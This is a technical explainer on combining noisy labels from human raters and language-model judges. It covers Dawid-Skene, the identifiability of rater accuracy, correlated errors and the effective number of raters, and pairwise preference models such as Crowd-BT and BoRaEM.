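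Raykar and Yu also use the score to remove raters automatically. Their algorithm starts from a prior that pulls every rater's score toward zero, and it estimates the strength of each rater's pull from the data. It then drops the raters with the strongest pull and refits the model. Raykar and Yu report answers at least as accurate as those of earlier methods, with far fewer raters. The main benefit is probably the money saved on future labels, because a well-fitted Dawid-Skene model already gives almost no weight to a rater whose labels carry no information.

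### Item content

When each item has only one or two labels, raters overlap too little to check one another well. The content of the items can then provide more evidence, since messages with similar wording often deserve the same label. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) therefore train a classifier while estimating the raters' accuracies. They had medical scans in mind, where radiologists disagree about whether a spot is cancerous and only a biopsy can settle the question.

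In Dawid-Skene, every item starts with the same prior probability π, the share of items whose answer is yes. Raykar and colleagues replace π with c_i, the classifier's predicted probability of yes for item i:

ln(odds of yes) = ln(c_i/(1 − c_i)) + Σ over raters of ln(P(their label if yes) / P(their label if no))

The prediction is thus a prior, and it adds to the raters' weights like another vote, one that counts for more when the classifier is more confident about the item. In the earlier example, the three raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the first says yes and the other two say no, the labels alone give yes a probability of 49%. The classifier then effectively decides the answer, since predicting yes with 80% probability raises this to 79%, and predicting it with 20% probability lowers it to 19%.

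The classifier can override a single label even more easily. Suppose that a rater who is right 80% of the time says yes, and the classifier gives yes a 5% chance. The combined probability of yes is 17%. The M-step of EM then trains the classifier toward 17% and scores the rater by counting the label as 0.17 of a correct yes and 0.83 of a false alarm. The rater's estimated specificity falls, so their next yes will carry less weight.

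Several independent labels per item can outweigh a mistaken classifier and correct it. Raykar and colleagues also start the procedure with the raters' vote shares, so the classifier learns from the raters before it is used to help estimate their reliability. They acknowledge that two of their assumptions fail in their own field. Some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion, so their accuracy depends on the item, and nearly all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer, so their errors are not independent.

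The method works with any classifier that can learn from probabilities. If a classifier accepts only definite labels, a developer can represent a 0.8 probability of yes with ten copies of the item, eight labeled yes and two labeled no.

Ibrahim and colleagues observe that joint training often performs better than estimating the answers first and then training a classifier, although the two-stage approach is computationally lighter and easier to analyze. Wullschleger and colleagues compared several joint methods with a classifier trained on majority labels. Some made more accurate predictions, but none significantly improved both accuracy and calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. The researchers did not tune the methods' settings, which may have affected the results. Calibration matters here because the formula uses c_i without correcting it, so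 an overconfident classifier gets too much weight relative to the raters.

### Better ways to fit the model

Some methods keep the Dawid-Skene model, or its one-coin version, but estimate it differently. The spectral method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues finds starting values for EM by dividing raters into three groups and averaging each group's labels on every item. Given an item's latent answer, the three averages are independent, so the average products of two groups' labels, and of all three groups' labels, depend only on the groups' confusion matrices and on how common each answer is. Tensor decomposition recovers the groups' matrices from these products, but it doesn't show which latent answer each set of error rates belongs to. The method matches each set to the label it favors, so the average rater in each group has to favor the correct label. Comparing a rater's labels with another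 group's average then gives that rater's own matrix. The extra work is worthwhile when EM reaches different results from different starting values.

In 2011, Karger, Oh and Shah developed a message-passing algorithm for yes-or-no questions, which sends numbers between raters and items. The number sent from an item to a rater summarizes the other raters' weighted labels on that item, and the number sent from the rater to the item summarizes how well the rater's labels on all their other items fit the current estimates. Both numbers leave out the rater's own label on that item. This keeps the label from directly confirming the reliability of the rater who gave it, which EM does not do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that the theory assumes the developer assigns items at random, with the same number of raters for every item and the same number of items for every rater.

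### How the methods compare

*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared 17 methods on five data sets with known answers. The first four rows of the table below come from that paper, and the last two from the 2026 comparison by Wullschleger and colleagues. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Task | Measure | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD |
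|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two descriptions match the same product? | F1 | 59.1% | 71.6% | 60.2% |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | Accuracy | 93.3% | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| How relevant is a document? | Accuracy | 54.2% | 61.3% | 53.6% |
| How adult is a website? | Accuracy | 36.0% | 36.1% | 36.5% |
| Which look-alike animal is this? | F1 | 81.2% | 84.3% | 82.4% |
| Which genre is this music? | F1 | 69.4% | 77.1% | 78.8% |

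A confusion matrix is worth its extra parameters when raters make one kind of error much more often than the other, because a single ability score can't express that imbalance. This happens in the product task, where a rater who spots one difference can safely answer "different" but must check every detail to answer "same".

Weighting raters can also make results worse. On document relevance, two methods that use one weight per rater got 48.2% and 45.3% of the labels right, well below majority vote. In every data set a few raters gave most of the labels, whereas message passing assumes that the work is assigned evenly. On the product task, Karger, Oh and Shah's algorithm had an F1 of 50.3%, also below majority vote.

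Zheng and colleagues found no method that was consistently best, but they recommend Dawid-Skene because it is robust and has little overhead. It took 11 seconds on the relevance data, while GLAD took 98 minutes. Much of that gap may come from the software, since Whitehill and colleagues fitted GLAD to a million images in about ten minutes. Using 20 gold questions per rater to set the starting reliabilities changed Dawid-Skene's accuracy by no more than 1.2 points on any data set, though most of those gold results were simulated.

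The two tasks from 2026 show how much the best choice of model depends on the amount of data. The animal images had about 47,000 labels from 20 raters, or roughly 11 labels for each free entry in the raters' confusion matrices. Dawid-Skene did well there, partly because raters confused particular species. The music clips had about 2,650 labels from 44 raters, whose matrices have 3,960 free entries in total. MACE, which has far fewer parameters, had the highest F1 on the music, at 79.8%, but only 82.3% on the animals.

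Item response models had the best F1 scores on four of the six data sets in this comparison, though by small margins. The most consistent of these models combined item difficulty with a confusion matrix for each rater. Wullschleger and colleagues caution that ability estimates may be biased against people with "valid, but non-majority views".

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and the errors these models share are a serious problem for all these methods. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined nine language models on MNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another. Majority vote got 72.0% right, Dawid-Skene 70.7%, and even weights based on known answers only 72.2%. Nine independent raters of the same quality should have reached about 94%. On three other data sets, Dawid-Skene was within a percentage point of majority vote. When models make the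 same mistakes, their agreement raises their estimated reliability.

Weighting raters also works for language models when their errors are independent. In simulations with six such raters, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that learned weights beat majority vote whenever the raters differed in quality.

Weights can also improve the probabilities attached to the answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combined language models' votes on four benchmarks and used half of the known answers to calibrate the results. Weighting the votes by reliability before calibration lowered log loss, a penalty for misplaced confidence, by 30% to 70% compared with plain vote shares. This improvement is useful to a developer who wants training weights and already has many known answers, but it doesn't show that the chosen answers were right more often.

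### When majority vote is good enough

Published advice conflicts. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) recommends majority vote for 10 to 20 fairly good raters, on the grounds that complex models overfit to noise. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) states that more intricate methods can produce better labels. Both cite the same 2018 paper by Paun and colleagues. In practice, majority vote is the usual choice. The 2023 review found it in 34% of labeling data sets, and found Dawid-Skene in only two publications. The creators of 46% of the data sets did not clearly report how they settled disagreements.

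Majority vote is good enough when many raters of similar quality label each item and err independently. Zheng and colleagues suggest it for anyone with more than 20 labels per item who wants a simple method. One of the image sets in the 2026 comparison had about 51 labels per image, and majority vote got 99.2% of them right, so other methods could barely improve on it. Majority vote is also a sensible fallback when raters have labeled too few items for anyone to estimate their reliability.

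A developer who is unsure can run majority vote and Dawid-Skene on the same labels and ask an expert to check a sample of the items where the answers differ. Any difference in accuracy between the methods comes from those items. The expert usually has few items to check, because the methods tend to agree on most of them, but the check can't detect mistakes that both methods share.

| Data situation | Suitable model | Main risk |
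|---|---|---|
| Many labels per item from similar, independent raters | Majority vote | A shared mistake looks like consensus |
| Long records per rater and few categories | Dawid-Skene | Rare categories have too few labels |
| Several labels per item and widely varying difficulty | GLAD or another item response model | Contested items count as merely hard |
| Short records and many careless raters | MACE | Sincere dissent counts as guessing |
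| One or two labels per item and informative content | Classifier trained jointly with rater accuracies | The classifier overrules raters who are right |
| Language models that share errors | Majority vote, checked against known answers | Extra votes add little information |

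## Checking whether the data can identify reliable raters

The models described so far assume that raters err independently and that most of them do better than chance. The labels alone can never confirm that most raters beat chance, and they can only partly confirm that errors are independent.

### What agreement among three raters reveals

Suppose that yes and no answers are equally common and that each rater is as accurate on one as on the other. Score a yes as +1 and a no as −1. A rater's label then equals the correct answer multiplied by z, where z is +1 if the rater is right and −1 if the rater is wrong. For a rater with accuracy p, the average of z is

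s = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A perfect rater has an s of 1, a coin-flipper 0, and a rater who is always wrong −1.

Multiplying two raters' labels cancels the correct answer, because its square is always 1. What remains is z_A × z_B, which is +1 when the raters agree and −1 when they disagree. If they err independently, the average of this product equals the product of their averages:

agreement rate − disagreement rate = s_A × s_B

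Anyone can compute the left side without an answer key. Say that A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Then s_A s_B = 0.48, s_A s_C = 0.32 and s_B s_C = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only A:

s_A² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So s_A is 0.8, s_B is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and s_C is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, which gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Two raters would not be enough to determine them, because an agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 100% and 74%.

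Zhang, Chen and colleagues use this formula to find starting values for EM in the one-coin model. The same products appear when there are more raters. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) proves that, for independent raters, the covariance between any two different raters is the product of one number for each rater, so the covariances form a rank-one matrix. Those numbers rank the raters by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on yes items and on no items. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) also uses the pattern among triples of raters to estimate the accuracies themselves.

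The estimates can be very imprecise, because the formula divides by a measure of how well the other two raters agree. In the earlier ten-question example, B and C agreed on exactly half the questions, so s_B s_C was estimated as zero and the formula gave no finite estimate for A. This is why EM estimated A's reliability as 1.00.

If rater A is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 80% and 70% of the time, it takes about 700 shared questions to estimate A's accuracy with a standard error of three percentage points. With an answer key, it would take 100. If all three raters are right 60% of the time, the same precision takes roughly 5,000 shared questions without a key and about 270 with one.

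### Two solutions with the same agreement rates

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% give s values of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4. Their products are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so these three raters also agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions. This sign ambiguity arises because the formula gives the square of s, and collecting more labels doesn't help to choose between the two roots.

Determining the sign requires an outside assumption, usually that most raters beat chance. Gao and Zhou use a version of this assumption. They average the estimated reliabilities and reverse every answer if the average is one half or less. Their guarantee requires the true average to exceed one half by a small margin, about 1.4 percentage points with 20 raters and 10,000 items. Ibrahim and colleagues note that knowing that one rater beats chance would also be enough.

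Requiring most raters to beat chance is different from requiring the average rater to beat it. If six raters are right 55% of the time and four are right 10% of the time, most beat chance but the average accuracy is 37%. Gao and Zhou's rule would then reverse all the answers. The four could be saboteurs, or people who misread the instructions as asking for the worse response.

With more than two labels, the ambiguity covers every way of renaming the latent answers, so four categories give 24 possibilities. The spectral method resolves this in the usual way, by assuming that raters favor the correct label.

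Assuming that most raters beat chance is reasonable for factual questions with clear instructions, but much less safe for trick questions. In preference data, the assumption also determines whose values count as correct when groups disagree. A learned reward can have its sign reversed in the same way.

### Copying can look like reliability

Suppose that B and C give identical answers, perhaps because one person runs both accounts, and are right 60% of the time. A works independently and is right 90% of the time. B and C agree on every question, and each agrees with A on 58%. The three products are 1, 0.16 and 0.16, so the formula gives

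s_B² = s_C² = (1 × 0.16) / 0.16 = 1

s_A² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 1 = 0.0256

The estimated accuracies are 100% for B, 100% for C and 58% for A. The procedure adopts the copied answers, 40% of which are wrong, and gives very little weight to A, the only good rater.

These estimates also reproduce the three agreement rates exactly, but this is not evidence that the model is correct, because estimating three unknown accuracies uses all three rates and leaves none to test the model.

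Adding more raters doesn't necessarily fix this. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compute each rater's starting value from the two other raters who agree or disagree with each other most strongly. This is sensible when raters are independent, because it keeps the denominator away from zero. But if two raters copy each other, they are the strongest pair, so the method uses them to compute everyone else's starting value.

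Even occasional copying can reverse a ranking. Suppose B and C each put a random half of the questions to the same chatbot and answer the rest themselves. Each rater's own answers are right 70% of the time, and so are the chatbot's. Only a quarter of the questions are put to the chatbot by both raters, and the correlation between their errors is only 0.25. Yet B and C are each estimated to be 80% accurate, while an independent rater who is right 90% of the time is estimated to be 76% accurate.

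### How often raters share errors

Language models often exceed that correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% and 13% of the time, respectively.

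Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

Accurate models often give the same answer even when their errors are independent. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore subtract the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show from the observed agreement, much as kappa does. Their measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. Mistakes overlapped more among more accurate models. Question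 difficulty explained little of this trend.

These were mostly older models, but the pattern also holds for recent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent raters would.

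A common way to express the loss is the effective number of raters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ stays at 0.39, the effective number never exceeds 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many raters join. The table includes *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check labels for online shopping.

| Raters | Average error correlation | Effective number |
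|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 families (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 model configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 5 open-weight models with 2 prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 3 frontier models from 3 companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The effective number measures redundancy and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. The panel in *SynthAVE* still outperformed each of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

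Some of the correlation comes from difficulty, because many raters get the same hard items wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 human labels on each item. These simulated people could not copy one another, but their effective number was still only 4.0 to 5.8. So an effective number well below the headcount does not prove copying. The nine models' effective number was much further below their headcount. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between their accuracy on the main test and the accuracy independent raters would have achieved.

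All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. No method that relies on these models' agreement can find such mistakes, because the models don't disagree on those items.

### Four checks, in order

The first check is whether raters share enough items. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the full Dawid-Skene model is identifiable, apart from the names of the categories, if at least three raters label enough of the same items and each rater's labels distinguish all the categories. A developer can start by counting the items each pair of raters has in common.

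In preference data, any two raters have often labeled very few of the same comparisons. If 200 raters supply three labels for each of 10,000 comparisons, and the developer assigns the work at random, each rater labels 150 comparisons but shares only 1.5 on average with any other rater. Comparing each rater with everyone else combined may still give usable reliability estimates, but the overlap between two particular raters is too small to show whether they copy each other.

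One remedy, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues credit to a reviewer, is to divide the items into small groups and assign a different set of raters to each. With 40 teams of five, each with its own 250 comparisons, any two teammates would share 75 at no extra cost. That is enough to detect near-identical answers, though not to estimate accuracy precisely. But each team now has its own sign ambiguity, and two people who copy each other do more damage in a team of five than in a pool of 200.

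The next check compares how often each pair of raters agrees with how often the fitted model predicts they will. It requires at least four raters, since four raters have six pairwise agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies. A mismatch suggests residual correlation, which *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* recommends looking for before fitting a more complicated model.

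The pair that agrees more often than an independent model predicts may be the honest one. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, B 80%, and C and D 60% with identical answers. The best-fitting independent model gives C and D perfect accuracy, so it predicts their constant agreement. It estimates A's accuracy at 58% and B's at 56%, and therefore predicts that A and B agree on 51% of questions. They actually agree on 74%, so A and B appear to be colluding.

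Chance also produces suspicious pairs. Two hundred raters form 19,900 pairs, and about 1,000 of them would fail a test of independence at the 5% level even if everyone worked independently. A cluster of raters who all agree with each other more than predicted is better evidence of copying than a single such pair. If nearly every pair agrees more than predicted, varying difficulty is a more likely explanation than copying. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of raters, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable, so a low average doesn't guarantee a reliable majority vote.

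The third check is to refit the model with only one member of each suspected group. The table shows what happens to the four raters when D is left out.

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate with all four | Estimate without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 58% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| D, identical to C | 60% | 100% | not included |

A change this large means that C and D's high estimates depended on each other. It does not prove that the second fit is right, because the agreement rates would be exactly the same if C and D were perfect and A and B shared a misconception.

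Developers therefore need other reasons to suspect a group, such as shared accounts, submission times, training or prompts. For language models, the company name is not a reliable guide to which models make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors all came from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

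A final check is to compare the estimates with a few gold questions. If C is perfect, C will answer ten out of ten correctly, but a rater who is right 60% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of doing so. Gold questions also resolve the sign ambiguity quickly, because the two solutions give opposite answers to every question. Smaller differences take more data to detect, and distinguishing 85% accuracy from 70% requires several dozen gold questions per rater.

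Gold questions can also show which errors raters share, if the questions include the kinds of items where shared mistakes are likely. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 items with known answers. The answer key can contain some errors. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of their reference labels, the estimated correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

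### Models that allow dependence

If the checks show dependence, the simplest response is to drop redundant raters or recruit different ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and weaker open-weight models. Adding five of the weaker models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of raters from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But less redundancy did not guarantee better answers, since the three frontier models in the table reached 93.3% on their own.

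A developer who can't change the raters can use a model, described by Ibrahim and colleagues, that gives each group of related raters its own latent answer, which may differ from the correct one. The procedure sorts raters into groups by how their labels correlate, combines the labels within each group, and then treats each group as a single rater. A hundred copies of one account would count roughly as one person. The result depends on sorting the raters correctly, and the final step again needs at least three independent groups. Raters who agree because they received the same good training or share values may also lose influence.

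*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* adds a term for each pair of raters instead. With votes J_j of 0 or 1 and a latent answer y,

P(votes given y) ∝ exp(Σ_j h_j(y) J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk(y) J_j J_k)

Here h_j(y) describes rater j's tendency to vote yes when the answer is y, and W_jk(y) describes how strongly raters j and k tend to vote yes together. If every W is zero, the raters are independent. If the W terms are the same for both answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for redundancy. If the W terms differ between answers, the rule also has to depend on which raters voted together.

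The paper tested this on six language models without fitting to known answers. On whether a passage answers a question, the full model got 90% of answers right, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. The full model also did better on whether a comment is toxic (79% compared with 72%) and whether a summary is correct (68% compared with 61%).

These are large gains, but the model needs far more data. With six raters it has 43 parameters, while the independent version has 13, and the experiments used between 1,000 and 3,000 items for fitting. With 50 raters, there would be 2,450 pairwise terms alone. Exact fitting also becomes impractical with many raters, because each added rater doubles the number of possible vote patterns. The paper's theory does not cover the approximations used instead.

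The rules can also be hard to defend to the people they overrule. In one case from the paper's proofs, raters lean moderately toward no when the answer is no. When the answer is yes, they are nearly unanimous, usually for yes but sometimes for no, so a near-unanimous no is evidence for yes. This inference is correct if the model is right, but a developer would need to check it against known answers before trusting it.

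Other attempts to correct for correlation have been less successful. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used known answers to choose weights that minimize correlated errors. On preference pairs, those weights closed 21% of the gap between the accuracy of majority vote and the accuracy expected from independent raters, but on another data set they did worse than majority vote.

Hossain and colleagues found that the best rule depends on whether most raters share the errors or only a small group does. They therefore trained a selector to choose among majority vote, a 75% supermajority and two rules that adjust for shared errors, using 100 trusted examples from each new data set. It chose majority vote on all eight data sets about factual accuracy.

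## Weighting raters in pairwise preference data

Raters of language model output usually say which of two responses is better. A developer can treat each comparison as an item with two possible labels, or three if raters may call a tie, and fit the Dawid-Skene model as before. That model can compare two raters only on pairs they have both labeled. The Bradley-Terry model can use more of the data, because it gives every response a score and each comparison is evidence about two scores. It can therefore compare raters who never saw the same pair, if their pairs have responses in common.

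Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, simulated 100 raters of mixed quality who gave 4,000 labels in total on comparisons among 100 items. Their method ordered about 95% of item pairs correctly with one label on each of 4,000 pairs, but only about 80% with 20 labels on each of 200 pairs. In both cases, its estimates of the raters' reliability had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the true values. So one label per pair is enough when items recur, as they did here, where each item appeared in 80 comparisons on average.

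Language model responses rarely recur across comparisons. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected two responses to each prompt for *HelpSteer2*, for example, so each response appears in only one comparison. If each comparison has a single label, the best fit always treats every rater as perfect and scores the chosen response far above the other, so the data contain no evidence about reliability. The developer then needs either several labels per pair or a model that predicts scores from the text of the responses. RE-PO uses such a model, so it needs only one label per pair.

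Huang and colleagues note that very few public data sets have several labels per comparison, and that many leave out the raters' identities. Without identities, nobody can tell which labels came from the same person. Data sets may also lose much of their disagreement before release. For HelpSteer2, three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, and quality checks removed raters who often disagreed with others. The published data leave out about half of all ratings.

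HelpSteer2-Preference adds direct comparisons of the responses in HelpSteer2. Raters could not rate two responses as equally good, and Wang and colleagues dropped the 22% of pairs whose labels averaged roughly zero. Such filtering may help a reward model, but it removes the evidence that reliability estimates depend on. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref.

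### Two formulas for an unreliable rater

The method that Chen and colleagues tested is Crowd-BT, an extension of Bradley-Terry. It gives each rater k a number η_k, the probability that the rater reports the true preference instead of the opposite one:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = η_k σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_B − s_A)

Here s_A and s_B are the scores, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley-Terry curve. With η = 1 the formula is ordinary Bradley-Terry. With η = 0.5 the probability is always one half, so the rater's labels have no effect on the scores. With η = 0 the rater always reports the opposite preference.

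The scaled model instead multiplies the score difference by the rater's competence β_k:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(β_k (s_A − s_B))

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) derives the formula by assuming that each rater perceives the scores with random noise, and that more competent raters perceive them with less noise. The formula resembles GLAD, with the score gap in place of the item's easiness, so a competence of zero again means that the rater is guessing, and a negative competence means that the rater tends to choose the worse response.

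The table shows how often a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.8 and a scaled-model rater with β = 0.6 would each choose the better response.

| Comparison | Score gap | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Scaled model, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 98% | 79% | 92% |
| Close | 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 57% |

The two raters are indistinguishable on the close comparison. On easy comparisons, the Crowd-BT rater is right at most 80% of the time, while the scaled-model rater's accuracy approaches 100% as the gap grows. Crowd-BT therefore suits a rater who clicks without reading on some pairs, while the scaled model suits one who reads everything but misses fine differences.

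The formulas also differ in how they handle a label that contradicts the current scores. Suppose B leads by 4 and the rater in the table prefers A. Crowd-BT treats the label as a probable slip, so the label pulls the scores toward A only about a tenth as hard as it does in the scaled model. This is useful if the label was a misclick, but it makes Crowd-BT slower to correct B's lead if that lead is a mistake.

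Tests on real data don't settle which formula is better. Chen and colleagues asked 624 raters which of two texts was harder to read. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.6% for a version of the scaled model and 68.2% for ordinary Bradley-Terry. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores was worst, at 66.9%. Jin and colleagues, however, report that their scaled model outperformed earlier methods on text difficulty. They also note that, unlike Crowd-BT, it extends easily to rankings of three or more items.

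Neither formula has a term for habits such as favoring one side of the screen. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) points out that Crowd-BT gives consistently biased raters an η near 0.5 and so treats them as random. This is harmless for Carl, who always picks the response on the right, but it wastes information from someone who reads half the pairs and clicks on the right for the rest, because that rater picks the left response only after reading the pair. FactorBT, from the same paper, adds a term for such habits, much as MACE does for ordinary labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could be a habit, or that stronger models happened to write more of the second responses.

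Both formulas have the sign ambiguity, so the starting values matter. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with η = 1 for every rater if most raters are good. In a simulated crowd whose average reliability was one third, starting this way produced scores that ordered 11% of pairs correctly. Setting each rater's starting value from five gold pairs raised this to 90%.

### Why the scaled model leaves the scale open

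Doubling every score and halving every competence leaves the products β_k(s_A − s_B) unchanged, so the probability of every label stays the same. Attentive raters comparing similar responses would therefore produce the same data as raters half as competent comparing responses twice as far apart in score. We can use the scaled model to tell whether one rater is more competent than another, but not whether the whole pool is careless. Adding the same number to every score also leaves the label probabilities unchanged.

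The usual remedy is to choose one solution by convention. After each round of fitting, the procedure subtracts the average score from every score, divides the results by their root mean square (a measure of their typical size), and multiplies every rater's competence by that root mean square. Suppose three responses have scores 3, 1 and −1, and a rater has competence β = 0.5. Centering gives 2, 0 and −2, whose root mean square is 1.63. The final scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the rater's competence becomes 0.82. Together, these changes leave the rater's predicted choices the same.

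Normalization doesn't affect the ranking, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) also normalizes its consensus scores before evaluating them. But it means that a competence of 0.8 in one data set is not comparable with 0.8 in another, so a fixed cutoff for excluding raters makes little sense. The scale also matters if the scores become rewards. Reinforcement learning usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so doubling the scores halves the penalty's relative weight.

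In Crowd-BT the scale is not free in this way, because η limits how often a rater can be right on easy pairs. But if all the comparisons are close, the labels determine little more than the product of 2η − 1 and the score gap, so in practice the scale is again hard to pin down.

### BoRaEM step by step

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the scaled model with an EM procedure called BoRaEM, which starts every score at zero and every competence at 0.8. The positive starting competence selects one of the two solutions that the sign ambiguity allows.

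In Dawid-Skene, the E-step estimates the latent answers. BoRaEM's E-step estimates an auxiliary number for each comparison, which has no meaning of its own but turns the logistic curve into a quadratic one that is easy to maximize. If x is the rater's competence times the current score gap, the expected value of this number is

κ = tanh(x/2) / (2x)

which is 0.25 when x is close to zero and falls to 0.12 when x is 4.

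The M-step alternates between competences and scores. For each comparison i, let d_i be the current score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The rater's new competence is

β = ½ Σ d_i / (Σ κ_i d_i² + 1)

The sum in the numerator is large if the rater usually chose the higher-scored response, near zero if the choices were random, and negative if the rater usually chose the lower-scored one. The 1 in the denominator comes from a prior that pulls competence toward zero. If all the score gaps are 1 and a rater chose the higher-scored response in 7 of 10 comparisons, the first update gives a competence of 0.59. With 70 of 100, it gives 0.81.

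With the competences fixed, BoRaEM then chooses the scores that minimize

Σ κ_i (β d_i − 1/(2κ_i))²

plus a small penalty on large scores. The sum covers all comparisons, each with its own rater's β. This takes one set of linear equations. A rater with zero competence drops out of it, and one with negative competence pulls the scores toward the responses they rejected. BoRaEM repeats the two updates several times, normalizes, and returns to the E-step until the average log-likelihood rises by less than one millionth.

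The published pseudocode updates competences before scores. If all scores start at zero, this would set every competence to zero and the procedure would stay there, so an implementation should update the scores first in the first round. Without the penalty, the equations for the scores have a unique solution only if a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. When raters only compare responses to the same prompt, no chain connects responses to different prompts.

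Shejole and colleagues prove that each M-step ends close to its best possible solution, but under conditions that real data will rarely meet. The number of comparisons has to grow with the number of raters times the number of items. In their largest real data set, that product is 37 million, but there are only 250,000 comparisons. The theorem also requires all scores to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so a fully competent rater would prefer the best item to the worst at most 55% of the time.

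### Spammers and adversarial raters

In the FaceAge data set, 4,091 raters compared photographs of faces and said which person was older. The true ages are known. BoRaEM ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly and ordinary Bradley-Terry 79.0%. Weighting the raters probably helped so little because FaceAge's creators had already used gold pairs with large age gaps to remove bad raters. On a version of the reading-difficulty data, Crowd-BT was best with 70.0%, followed by BoRaEM with 69.6% and ordinary Bradley-Terry with 68.0%. BoRaEM's clearest advantage was speed. It took 7 seconds on FaceAge, compared with 138 for Crowd-BT and 83 for Jin and colleagues' way of fitting the scaled model.

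The weights mattered when Shejole and colleagues added bad raters to FaceAge. Three tests each added one kind: raters who chose at random, raters who always favored one side of the screen, and raters who deliberately gave the wrong answer. A fourth test mixed all three in equal numbers. Each added rater made as many comparisons as the average original rater. As the added raters' share of the pool rose to 44%, methods based on the scaled model held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while ordinary Bradley-Terry deteriorated badly. The added raters were always a minority, so the experiment did not test what happens when most raters are adversarial.

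Weighting raters can also make results worse. In simulations without adversaries, ordinary Bradley-Terry did better than the methods that estimate competence when data were scarce, for example when 500 raters made only 2,000 comparisons in total. Four comparisons are very little evidence of a rater's competence, so BoRaEM's prior pulls the estimate toward zero, and the method treats a newcomer almost like a spammer. A developer who expects most newcomers to be decent could instead center the prior on the pool's average competence.

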